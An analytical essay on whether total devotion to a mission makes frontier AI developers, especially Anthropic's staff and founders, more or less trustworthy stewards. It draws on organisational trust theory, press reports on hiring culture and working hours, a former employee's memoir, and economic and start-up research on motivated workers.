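# Total devotion to the mission and the trustworthiness of AI developers

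## What is total devotion, and what makes a steward trustworthy?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the people who work in them. Many of these people think AI could do enormous good or enormous harm. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Some people at these companies have responded by arranging their whole lives around making AI turn out well. Mission devotion is commitment to one overriding goal, and it is total when a person gives up other goals and ties, or makes them serve that goal.

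People disagree sharply about whether such devotion is reassuring. Some want AI in the hands of people who care about nothing but getting it right. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, advertises "one goal and one product", a safe AI far more capable than humans. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever launches AI firm focused on safety above all* quoted its plan for a team "dedicated to focusing on SSI and nothing else". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a 2025 memo quoted by Gizmodo that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries." Others fear such people. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) wrote of "the recklessness of those who believe absolutely in their own rectitude", and in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Bucar (2026) argued that tech leaders' beliefs about humanity's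 ultimate future are shaping AI behind closed doors.

### Intensity, exclusivity and object

Devotion can vary independently in its intensity, exclusivity and object. Intensity is how much effort, thought and feeling a person puts into the goal. Exclusivity is how much of the rest of life the person gives up for it. The object is what the person is devoted to, such as a cause, a company or a leader.

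Suppose Ana and Ben are safety engineers at the same company. Both work seventy hours a week and lie awake worrying about the same bugs. Ana also sings in a church choir, and on Thursdays she leaves at five whatever is happening at work. Ben has stopped seeing anyone outside the company and has broken off an engagement because it took up his evenings. They work the same hours, but only Ben's devotion is total. It would still be total if he later married a colleague and they spent their dinners planning work, because the marriage would then serve the mission.

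Ana has kept ordinary attachments, which are ties and interests outside the mission, such as family, friends, faith, place and hobbies. Many people assume that these improve judgment. In an interview that Fortune (2026) quoted, Altman recalled that many people expected fatherhood to lead to better decisions "for humanity as a whole". Psychologists make a related distinction between harmonious passion, which leaves room for the rest of a person's life, and obsessive passion, which controls the person and conflicts with the rest of their life.

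It is harder to observe what someone is devoted to. Take Carla and Dev, who work equally hard and have given up equally much. Carla wants AI to harm nobody, while Dev wants the company to win. On most days they behave identically, since building the company's next model seems to serve both aims. Their reactions differ when a rival publishes a better safety method, which delights Carla and depresses Dev, or when their own company drops a safety test to meet a launch date. A colleague devoted to the founder might follow the founder to a competitor.

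Real cases are less clear. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. The founders seem to have put a cause ahead of a company. But some of the former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, so the departure does not settle what each founder was devoted to.

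Colleagues in a mission-driven company may also be devoted to different things. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalled a lunch at which one employee said that everyone was there because they worried about existential risk, and another replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things. Employees can also become attached partly to their leaders. Amodei guides Anthropic's staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Those talks might tie employees to the cause, to Amodei or to both, though the joking name suggests that at least some employees keep a certain distance.

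### What trust requires

A steward, such as a pension trustee, holds power over something on behalf of others and answers to them for its use. Frontier AI developers are in a stranger position, because most of the people who are vulnerable to their decisions never appointed them and have few ways to dismiss them.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most useful definition of trust for this purpose, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect them to do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense differs from cooperation, because you can cooperate with someone you distrust if a third party will punish them for cheating you. It also differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and the staff respond by keeping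 bad news to themselves. Totally devoted people may also be unusually predictable, because one goal explains most of what they do, but that is no reason to be comfortable with what they will do.

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work on what makes a person worth trusting, some of which listed as many as ten characteristics, and reduced them to three. (They noted that Aristotle had arrived at a similar trio, in describing what makes a speaker persuasive.)

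**Ability** is the set of skills that lets someone have influence within a particular domain. Those skills may not carry over to other domains. An excellent analyst may be bad with customers, and someone who can train a frontier model may have no special skill in judging how it will affect a labour market or an election.

**Benevolence**, or goodwill, is the extent to which the trusted person wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit to themselves. Mayer and colleagues had in mind a specific attachment, like a mentor's to a protégé, so it is unclear whether people who say they serve all of humanity can have this kind of goodwill. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, argued that being good means loving "something *specific*", such as a person, a tree, a nation or a principle, and helping it to flourish. Vendrov, who used to work at Anthropic, thinks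 that both Anthropic and OpenAI fail this test. But a public health official may save thousands of strangers without feeling attached to any of them. Still, someone can care about humanity in the abstract and be indifferent to the particular people their decisions harm, and goodwill has to satisfy those people's point of view.

**Integrity** means holding to a set of principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of someone committed solely to seeking profit at all costs. Even if that person is consistent, anyone who rejects the principle will see them as lacking integrity. The same argument applies to a noble mission. A developer who holds unwaveringly to "make AI go well, whatever it takes" is consistent, but the people affected may well not accept "whatever it takes".

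A steward needs all three qualities because none makes up for the lack of another. Mayer and colleagues illustrated this with an employee choosing a mentor. An honest mentor who knows little about the company cannot help much. A well-meaning but incompetent one may take the employee's problem to the wrong person and damage the employee's career. An honest, skilled mentor with no attachment to the employee may use the employee's admitted mistakes to benefit the company at the employee's expense. They also described an able manager who favours one employee while treating others badly. The favoured employee gains, but has to wonder when the manager will betray them.

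Mayer and colleagues built their model for one person's trust in another inside an organisation, so applying it to a company and millions of strangers is something of a stretch. They proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the trusting person has little evidence of benevolence, and that benevolence matters more as the two get to know each other. Most people will never know the head of an AI company that well, so they will have to judge largely by whether the company's deeds match its words. The model also concerns *perceived* qualities and each observer's general readiness to trust, so a skilled deceiver could score well on it. Here, trustworthiness means the qualities that people actually have, so a survey showing that the public trusts a company is weak evidence that the company deserves it.

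### Agents and stewards

Scholars of corporate governance have long argued over how far owners can rely on the managers who run their companies. Agency theorists assume that managers' interests may diverge from those of owners, so they recommend monitoring and incentive pay to restrain self-interested managers. Stewardship theorists hold that some managers take on the owners' aims as their own. If a manager is already a steward, such controls have much less to correct. *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms* (2017) explains that the two theories make competing predictions about which controls work, and that researchers have found support for both in family businesses.

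Agency theorists want different people to serve as chief executive and chair of the board, so that someone can check the executive, while stewardship theorists would let one person hold both posts. Donaldson and Davis tested the two views against company data in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* (1991). The results did not support agency theory and gave some support to stewardship theory. But the study measured success by shareholder returns, and an arrangement that pays shareholders well may do nothing for people outside the company.

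Devoted AI developers fit neither picture neatly. Researchers in this tradition mostly worry about selfishness. *Stewardship*, a study from Duke University, describes a good steward as a leader who puts the long-term interests of stockholders and other stakeholders ahead of self-interest. Someone who has given up money, leisure and family for a mission seems to pass that test. But the mission is distinct from both the leader's own interests and the stakeholders', and a leader who sacrifices everything personal to it can then sacrifice the stakeholders too. So unselfishness does not show that the leader's and stakeholders' interests align. Agency theory can account for this, since an agent's aims may differ from other people's without being selfish. To call a devoted developer a steward, one would also have to show that the mission, as the developer understands it, is what the affected people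 want.

### Two hypotheses

Total devotion may make frontier AI developers better stewards than they would otherwise be, or it may make them worse. The dispute between these two hypotheses becomes testable once each side states what it expects to find, and the predictions differ for each part of trustworthiness.

| Quality | If total devotion makes better stewards | If total devotion makes worse stewards |
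|---|---|---|
| Ability | Devoted people learn faster, work harder and catch more errors | They miss facts and risks that lie outside the goal |
| Goodwill | They give up money and status to protect the people affected | They accept harm to particular people for the sake of the goal |
| Integrity | They keep costly promises and object when colleagues break them | They excuse broken promises because the cause is good |

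The favourable hypothesis would be less plausible if totally devoted people broke their commitments more often than equally skilled colleagues with fuller lives, and the unfavourable one would be less plausible if they were just as honest and careful as those colleagues even when honesty set the mission back. Cases where the mission and the public interest conflict are the informative ones, because both hypotheses allow for good behaviour when the two align.

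The comparison also has to be about exclusivity. A finding that hard-working, enthusiastic people perform well is evidence in favor of intensity, and Ana has as much of that as Ben. The answer may also differ from row to row. Devotion that raised ability but lowered integrity would be especially worrying, because a more skilled person can do more damage.

### Reading the evidence

Much of the research is correlational, meaning that researchers measure two things and check whether they rise and fall together. If devoted employees are more honest, devotion may have made them so, but honest people may also be more inclined to devote themselves to causes, or a good manager may encourage both. In an experiment, researchers change one thing and assign people to conditions at random, which rules out most such alternatives. A quasi-experiment also studies the effect of a change, but without random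 assignment. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, ran one during a 14-month field study. They found that trust in top management rose after the introduction of an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, an order of events that a single survey could not have shown. Employees' views of managers' ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the gain.

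Researchers often report the size of a difference as an effect size, written *d* or *g* (*g* includes a correction for small samples). It is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If devoted employees average 75 on a test of judgment, others average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Even at 0.5, the groups overlap a great deal. If scores are normally distributed, about 31% of the lower-scoring group beat the higher group's average. An effect of that size could matter to a company hiring thousands of people, but it is little help in judging any one chief executive. Correlations are measured by *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that two measures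 have in common, so an *r* of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

No study measures devotion and stewardship together in AI developers. Most of the evidence comes from other groups, such as employees of ordinary firms or volunteers in laboratories, and may not apply to AI developers. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to give up their families for a cause; at most, they can get someone to concentrate on a goal for an hour. AI companies also choose their staff, in some cases for commitment to the mission, so their employees may differ from the usual research subjects in ways that nobody has measured. The companies' public record is more direct evidence, but it covers only a handful of organisations, all under commercial pressure, and there is no comparison group of AI companies whose leaders care little about the mission.

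## How devoted are the people who build frontier AI?

Many people at frontier AI companies work very long hours, and Anthropic screens its recruits for commitment to the mission. That is good evidence of intense devotion, but there is much less evidence of total devotion. Reporters can ask about hours and salaries, but they seldom learn what people have given up outside work. No frontier developer publishes figures on how many of its staff have put off marriage, children or saving for retirement. Most of the detailed reporting is about Anthropic, and much of it relies on anonymous sources.

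### How Anthropic screens recruits

Everyone who applies to Anthropic has to pass a culture interview, which Mills (2026) described in *Scoop*. Candidates talk about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant, who spoke anonymously, remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that interviewers get suggested questions rather than a full script, which Mills thought could explain the difference.

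A poster on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, wrote that they had honestly told an interviewer they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The poster added, "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer."

A Chinese account of the process, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), adds that the interviewer can come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical round. It says that candidates who worry only about flaws in particular products, rather than larger dangers from AI, are unlikely to pass, but that those who challenge the company with good reasons score well. If that is right, Anthropic wants people who will argue with it, although it may mostly hear from critics who already share its basic beliefs about AI.

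It is unclear how well the interview works. Applicants risk nothing by saying they would gladly let their shares become worthless, and those motivated mainly by money could learn from a coach what to say. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, which the founder of one coaching company told Bloomberg makes sense when the job could raise a salary by $200,000. The share-price question is also no help in distinguishing Ana from Ben, the two engineers who work the same hours but differ in how much of life they have given up. Both might be happy to lose the money, and nobody asks whether they still make time for things like choir practice.

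Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has said that the company has held culture interviews "since day one". The share-price question seems to be newer. Two former employees told Mills that it was not previously part of the interview, and posts on Blind show that candidates were asked it in 2025. Anthropic may have added it because its shares had become valuable enough to attract people who did not care about the mission.

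Dario Amodei also reportedly worries that newer hires are coming for the money, according to a single unnamed source cited in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (August 2026). Critics found this funny. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, pointed out that Anthropic pays some of the best salaries in the industry, and The Next Web called them the biggest in AI.

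Amodei told an interviewer in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture, according to Fortune (2026). The company then had 2,500 employees. By its stock market listing in November it had 5,300, so more than half of the staff had been there nine months or less. Paul Kedrosky, an investor quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), also estimated the median tenure at about nine months. Stories about the company's early years therefore describe people who are now a small minority of its staff.

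### Pledges and wealth

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This is stronger evidence of devotion than an interview answer, because they will have to part with money if they keep their word. d'Ancona put the founders' average fortune at $26.7 billion on paper, based on the price at which the shares began trading. Giving away 80% of that would still leave more than $5 billion, so the pledge does not require much personal hardship. But it does suggest that the founders want something more than to be as rich as possible. Before investing in Anthropic, one investor reportedly listed as a risk that Amodei might not really care about making money.

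Ordinary employees have become rich too. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reported that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price, and that an estimated 598 employees who were not founders held stakes of over $100 million. D'Ancona wrote that employees had pledged to donate 50% of their equity. Such wealth makes motives harder to judge, because someone who joined in 2022 to prevent a catastrophe and someone who joined to get rich would both have had good reason to stay until the listing.

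### Vendrov's memoir

The most detailed first-hand account is Vendrov's memoir, which covers October 2022 to May 2023. He took very few notes at the time, so he reconstructed the gist of conversations from memory, and he changed some personal details to protect people. He warns that emotionally intense moments are over-represented, partly because he remembers them best and partly because he can describe them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He held a junior job at Anthropic when it had about forty people, and he says he has very little idea what the company as a whole was or is like.

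Vendrov almost went elsewhere. He had an offer of a two-month contract at OpenAI, a long relationship had just ended, and he was still a little burned out from his own startup. Then an Anthropic co-founder took him aside to talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov said the government would act far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly and that they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join.

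A recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. The 80% figure for the founders comes from later reports. Vendrov wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer, and he said yes. If other recruits were equally unsure, a pledge may sometimes show only that a person wanted the job.

By November he had lost motivation. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would put its AI to beneficial use, but the company had already made most of those decisions. It was pursuing what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support, to earn revenue, raise more money and train bigger models. He also could not see how its main safety approach would work for much more capable systems. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism. He knew he tended to like his own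 grand theories too much, so he told himself to be more open-minded. "I swallow my doubts," he wrote.

The company's kitchen stocked what Vendrov considered the best croissants in the country, and one evening the company brought in a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder posted on Slack that the meal had made him uncomfortable because they were not there to get rich and eat caviar. He would have preferred it "if we just served rice and beans". This suggests that at least one founder wanted staff to see comfort as a distraction from the mission.

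In mid-December Vendrov went to the opera with a friend, who told him he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic. He agreed. He had a gut feeling that the company was not doing what mattered, but he kept losing the arguments, so he concluded he needed to work harder and find better evidence. He became very ill over Christmas. Later he told his manager that he was not getting to work on projects he believed in. The manager advised him to work more hours so that he could do both those projects and the work the company needed.

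Vendrov also describes lying awake at two in the morning, worrying that AI companies were giving their assistants the personality of a "traumatized bureaucrat". He messaged a stranger on Twitter who had raised the idea, and they talked by phone that night. When his teammates moved to another part of the office, he stayed behind because he could not bear to lose his window's view of a sliver of the Bay Bridge and a patch of sky.

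The memoir shows how devotion can lead someone to treat a doubt as a personal failing. Vendrov had reasons to think the strategy was wrong, and he responded by asking more of himself. His friend at the opera could see how he felt without settling any argument about AI. But he had arrived tired and newly single, so Anthropic may not have caused all his unhappiness. He also doesn't fit the description of total devotion very well, because he kept up a friendship, went to the opera and cared about the view.

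### What the Washington Post found

For a November 2026 report, The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including several current and former employees. In the excerpt that Slashdot published, staff call themselves "Ants" and feel that they are working with the smartest people on the world's most urgent problems. The Post wrote that people inside the company treat a set of beliefs as obvious and righteous, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. It described the core belief as the view that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world.

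One former employee, who left in 2026 and spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said staff at the company commonly reason that they are the responsible ones, so it is responsible for them to acquire more power. According to the Post, Anthropic gave culture interviews even to applicants for back-office and policy jobs. A hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a screenshot the Post saw. The text may well have been a joke, like "Dario Vision Quests", but both suggest that some insiders know how the company looks to outsiders.

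The fear behind the mission seems genuine, or at least long-standing. In a 2022 memo that became public through court records, Amodei told staff that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance of advanced AI destroying humanity or permanently stunting it. The journalist Kevin Roose visited the company in 2023 and found that "dread was a dominant theme" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He compared himself to a food writer at a trendy restaurant where the kitchen staff only want to discuss food poisoning.

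Other reporters have heard similar things, also largely from unnamed people. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo wrote that the company had perhaps the most "ideologically devoted" staff of any AI developer, and that some researchers called it "cultish". In a report by The Information, which appeared in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), an investor compared Amodei to a religious leader. A former employee said that staff saw the present as a once-in-a-civilisation opportunity, because AI's exponential progress would not last forever. Several others thought that Amodei's sense of historic mission had made staff more loyal. But the report also described recruits who had expected armchair philosophers and were surprised to find ambitious, accomplished researchers building superintelligent models.

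"We exist to make AI safe," Boris Cherny, a lead engineer at Anthropic, told an opinion columnist whose piece ArcaMax carried in February 2026. He said that anyone at the company would privately give the same reason for being there. This is surely too strong, since Vendrov's teammate had said at lunch that some of them just wanted to build cool things. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and was trying to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. But three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If staff are becoming more attached to the company than to the cause, these five people could be right to worry about too little devotion to safety, and the Post's sources could also be right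 to worry about too much faith in Anthropic.

### The other companies

Every large developer has a grand stated aim. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Elon Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, to understand the universe, and Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". These statements are weak evidence of devotion, because an employee can endorse any of them without sacrificing anything.

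Founders' accounts of their own motives are more specific, though founders have obvious reasons to flatter themselves. Sam Altman told US senators in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. Dario Amodei said on a podcast that he and his sister had always wanted to save the world together. But an unnamed person who was often in touch with Anthropic's founders when they left OpenAI told The Information that opposition to Altman had held the group together, and that they believed he would bring about the end of the world. If that is right, the founders were devoted partly to keeping a particular rival from controlling the technology.

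Rival recruiters seem to think that beliefs matter to at least some researchers. When Meta was offering AI researchers enormous pay in 2025, its leaders tried to win over Anthropic's staff by assuring them that Meta would move away from open-source AI, according to the column ArcaMax carried. Many people concerned about safety dislike releasing powerful models openly because anyone can then use or alter them. Meta would have had little reason to give this assurance if money alone had been enough.

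Staff turnover gives a rough idea of how attached people are to their companies. Fortune (2025) compared how well several companies held on to employees whom they had hired over the previous two years:

| Company | Share of recent hires retained |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. This fits the idea that Anthropic's mission attracts and keeps people. But Anthropic's shares were also rising fast, and DeepMind kept nearly as many of its staff without having a reputation as a cult.

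Some of the best-known researchers have shown little lasting attachment to any company. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, along with part of his startup's team. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that he left for OpenAI in June 2026. That month the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, which had also recently hired the xAI co-founder Ross Nordeen, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). These researchers may still be deeply devoted to AI research or to making AI safe.

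### Working hours

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Several compared their situation to war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said they were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years".

Someone who works 100 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has 12 of the week's 168 hours left, less than two a day, for eating, washing, travelling, and seeing family and friends. At 80 hours of work, they would have 32. Intensity and exclusivity are distinct, but very long hours involve both because they leave little time for anything else. Ana can sing in a choir while working 70 hours a week, but she would struggle to do so at 100. These figures are self-reported, though, and concern the most senior and sought-after staff.

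Similar reports continued in 2026. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* described weekend shifts and weeks of more than 70 to 90 hours at companies including Anthropic. TechSpot reported that a former OpenAI employee had told the BBC about frequent "crisis meetings", weekend work and "super cut-throat" reviews after which people could abruptly lose their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC. Some workers also said managers had moved them to AI teams without giving them a choice. People in that position may work long hours because they fear for their jobs, so long hours alone do not show devotion.

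Some smaller firms ask for something closer to total devotion. Sonatic, an AI startup, advertised a job that required on-site work seven days a week and came with free housing and a dating app subscription, according to Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025). Its 21-year-old chief executive said success was more likely "when everyone is focused on the mission together". The perks were meant to keep home and romance from getting in the way of work. Sonatic is not a frontier developer, and nothing comparable has come to light at the largest companies.

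The personal toll of this work mostly has to be inferred. In Interconnects' *Burning out*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalled that Apple had set up programmes to save the marriages of engineers who travelled constantly to China, and wrote that something similar was surely happening in AI. That is plausible, but he gave no figures. Lilian Weng's case is better documented but harder to interpret. In July 2026 she left Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company she had co-founded, saying that she was physically and mentally exhausted. Two days later, according to 凤凰网, she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead its research on AI that improves itself. She may have found the work impossible to give up, or exhaustion may have been only part of why she left.

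### Curiosity, money and private lives

People can work obsessively on AI without believing that they are saving anyone. Batson called it "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now", and that feeling would keep many scientists working on it whatever they thought about extinction. Researchers who change companies often explain why in public, and Decoder's *Money no longer matters to AI’s top talent* noted that their explanations range from pursuing a mission to becoming a poet. Few people would announce that they had moved for the money, so public farewells probably overstate the role of principle.

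The same goes for what recruits tell their new employer. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, hoping that rivals will copy the practice. Recruits who have just passed an interview about their values have good reason to give him a high-minded answer. A confidential survey of staff at several companies would be much more informative, especially if it asked what they had given up as well as why they had joined.

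The private lives of most people who build frontier AI remain largely unknown. Reporters look for the researcher who works 100 hours a week and have little reason to write about a colleague who goes home at six. One software engineer who recently joined Anthropic has blogged about having school-age children and taking up long bicycle rides, although the rides began during a break between jobs. Many of the company's more than 5,000 employees must have families and hobbies, but it is much harder to say how many still have time for them.

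## Does single-minded commitment make people and companies more effective?

Anthropic's culture interview makes business sense only if people who believe in a company's mission do better work than people who don't. There are good reasons to think they do. Much of the work at an AI company is hard to supervise. A manager can see that a researcher has run a safety test, but can't easily tell whether the researcher investigated an odd result or left it out. Someone who cares about the outcome will do the tedious checking when nobody is watching, and will keep going after repeated failures. Rivals may also find such people harder to hire away. If frontier AI is as dangerous as many of its developers think, the public has an interest in having people like that build it.

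### Why believers need smaller bonuses

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) turns this intuition into an economic model. An employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The employer can't observe effort, so it offers a fixed wage plus a bonus *b* for success. The worker chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort reduces the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, and θ is the value the worker puts on success for its own sake, which is zero for someone who only wants the money.

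The worker gains *b* + θ if the project succeeds, and so picks the *e* that makes *e*(*b* + θ) − *e*²/2 as large as possible. The answer is

*e* = *b* + θ

Belief in the mission therefore does exactly the same job as a bonus. The employer keeps π − *b* from a success, so it wants to maximise (*b* + θ)(π − *b*), and its best choice is

*b* = (π − θ)/2

or no bonus at all, if the worker values success at least as much as the employer does.

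Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and puts in effort of 0.3. A believer with a θ of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and puts in effort of 0.4, so the believer succeeds a third more often and is paid less for each success.

This assumes the worker has no very attractive alternative. When other employers compete for the same person, the market sets the bonus and the employer gets a discount equal to θ. High offers from rivals could therefore explain why a company full of believers, such as Anthropic, still pays some of the highest salaries in its industry.

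Besley and Ghatak also used the model to predict that, among mission-driven organisations whose workers have equally good alternatives, those that pay bigger bonuses will have staff who work less hard, because employers need bonuses most when their workers don't share the mission. They thought this kind of reasoning could explain why nonprofit hospitals make less use of performance bonuses for managers than for-profit hospitals do.

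### An election experiment

Inside real companies, people who choose a mission may be more diligent anyway. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by assigning people to missions at random. During the 2012 US presidential election, they recruited 207 college students whose politics they had surveyed a couple of weeks earlier. Each student first spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing letters to the college's donors, which showed how fast they worked. They then had another 15 minutes to do the same for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign, with letters to independent voters in a contested Ohio county. Everyone got $20 for this second round, and some also got 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

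Students matched with the candidate they preferred completed 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 completed by students who worked for the other candidate. Much of this gap came from the roughly one third of mismatched students who refused to stuff any letters. Only one of the 104 matched students refused. Among students who stuffed at least one letter, a match raised output by 19%.

The 72% figure also overstates what an ordinary employer could gain, since few people apply to a company that they want to fail. A better comparison is with people who are lukewarm. In the earlier survey, Carpenter and Gong let students split $100 between themselves and a campaign, and classed those who kept it all as having weak preferences. Matched students produced 27% more than this group, while mismatched students produced 43% less. This comparison is less secure than the main one because students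 were not randomly assigned to be lukewarm. Carpenter and Gong also reviewed earlier experiments in which people's work benefited a charity or similar cause, and most of the gains were between 10% and 32%.

As Besley and Ghatak would expect, paying students per letter raised output much more among mismatched students (86%) than among matched ones (13%). It made up about two-thirds of the output lost to a poor match. Many students who wanted a candidate to lose would still help him for a dollar a letter. Stuffing envelopes for a quarter of an hour is only a small betrayal of one's views, but an AI company whose employees stop believing in its mission might similarly be able to keep much of their effort by paying them more.

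The experiment also gives a little evidence on whether stronger commitment makes people more productive. Among matched students, those who had been willing to give more money to their candidate stuffed no more letters than the rest, so agreement with the mission seems to have been enough. But people can stuff only so many envelopes in 15 minutes, and greater enthusiasm might make more difference over five years of research.

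Workers may care about their employer's motives as well as the work itself. In the experiments in *What drives motivated agents*, people responded mostly to whether the employer shared their mission. If that holds in AI, a safety researcher who comes to think the company's leaders only want revenue may slow down even if the research hasn't changed. Vendrov's loss of motivation over Anthropic's commercial projects is consistent with this.

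### Commitment in Silicon Valley start-ups

The best-known evidence about whole companies comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s until June 2001. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, described the first 100 of them. The researchers interviewed founders about the "blueprint" they had in mind for relations with employees. Founders differed over what would attach people to the firm, what to look for in recruits and how to control the work. Thirty-six combinations of answers were possible, but many founders gave one of a few. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, used five basic blueprints:

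| Blueprint | What attaches employees | What the firm looks for | What controls the work | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms | 13 |
| Commitment | Love of the company | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
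| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 5 |

The other 70 of the 156 founders fit none of these types. Founders with a commitment blueprint wanted employees to feel they belonged to the company and identified with it. Anthropic is somewhat like these firms, since it screens every recruit for cultural fit.

Hannan and colleagues had enough information to study failure in 154 firms. They counted a firm as a failure if it disbanded, disappeared without trace or was acquired in a deal that observers regarded as unsuccessful. Twenty-eight firms failed, and none of them had started with a commitment blueprint. This record is striking, but only eleven firms had started with that blueprint. About a fifth of the other firms failed, and if eleven firms each had a one-in-five chance of failing, all of them would survive about 9% of the time.

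Commitment firms also went public sooner. In any given month, a private firm with a commitment founder was about 3.2 times as likely to go public as one with an engineering founder, after adjustment for industry, revenue, venture capital and market conditions. Hannan and colleagues' statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 7.6 times, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

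Commitment seems to have helped companies survive and go public, but the advantage disappeared after listing. The market value of commitment firms grew about 2% a month more slowly than that of engineering firms, a difference small enough to be chance. The market value of star firms, which recruit people for their talent and give them a lot of independence, grew 6% a month faster than that of engineering firms.

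Popular accounts have made the results look tidier than they were. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* called the commitment model "the winner" at predicting a stock market listing, which is fair. But Rigoglioso (2007), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that bureaucratic and autocratic firms had the highest failure rates. In the paper itself, neither type's failure rate differed significantly from that of engineering firms, and the estimated rate for bureaucracies was lower.

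Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. The project sampled only firms that had grown to at least ten employees and were still operating. If many founders tried to build a company on love and most ran out of money before hiring a tenth person, the survivors would look very robust because the sample would leave out the failures. Hannan and colleagues dealt with part of this by measuring failures only after each firm entered the sample, but that can't account for firms that failed earlier.

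Founders also described their original plans in hindsight, and the founder of a thriving company may remember more love than there was. Somewhat reassuringly, founders' recollections predicted how much administration a firm later built up, while current chief executives' own blueprints did not. If people had been fitting their stories to the present, the chief executives' answers should have matched it better.

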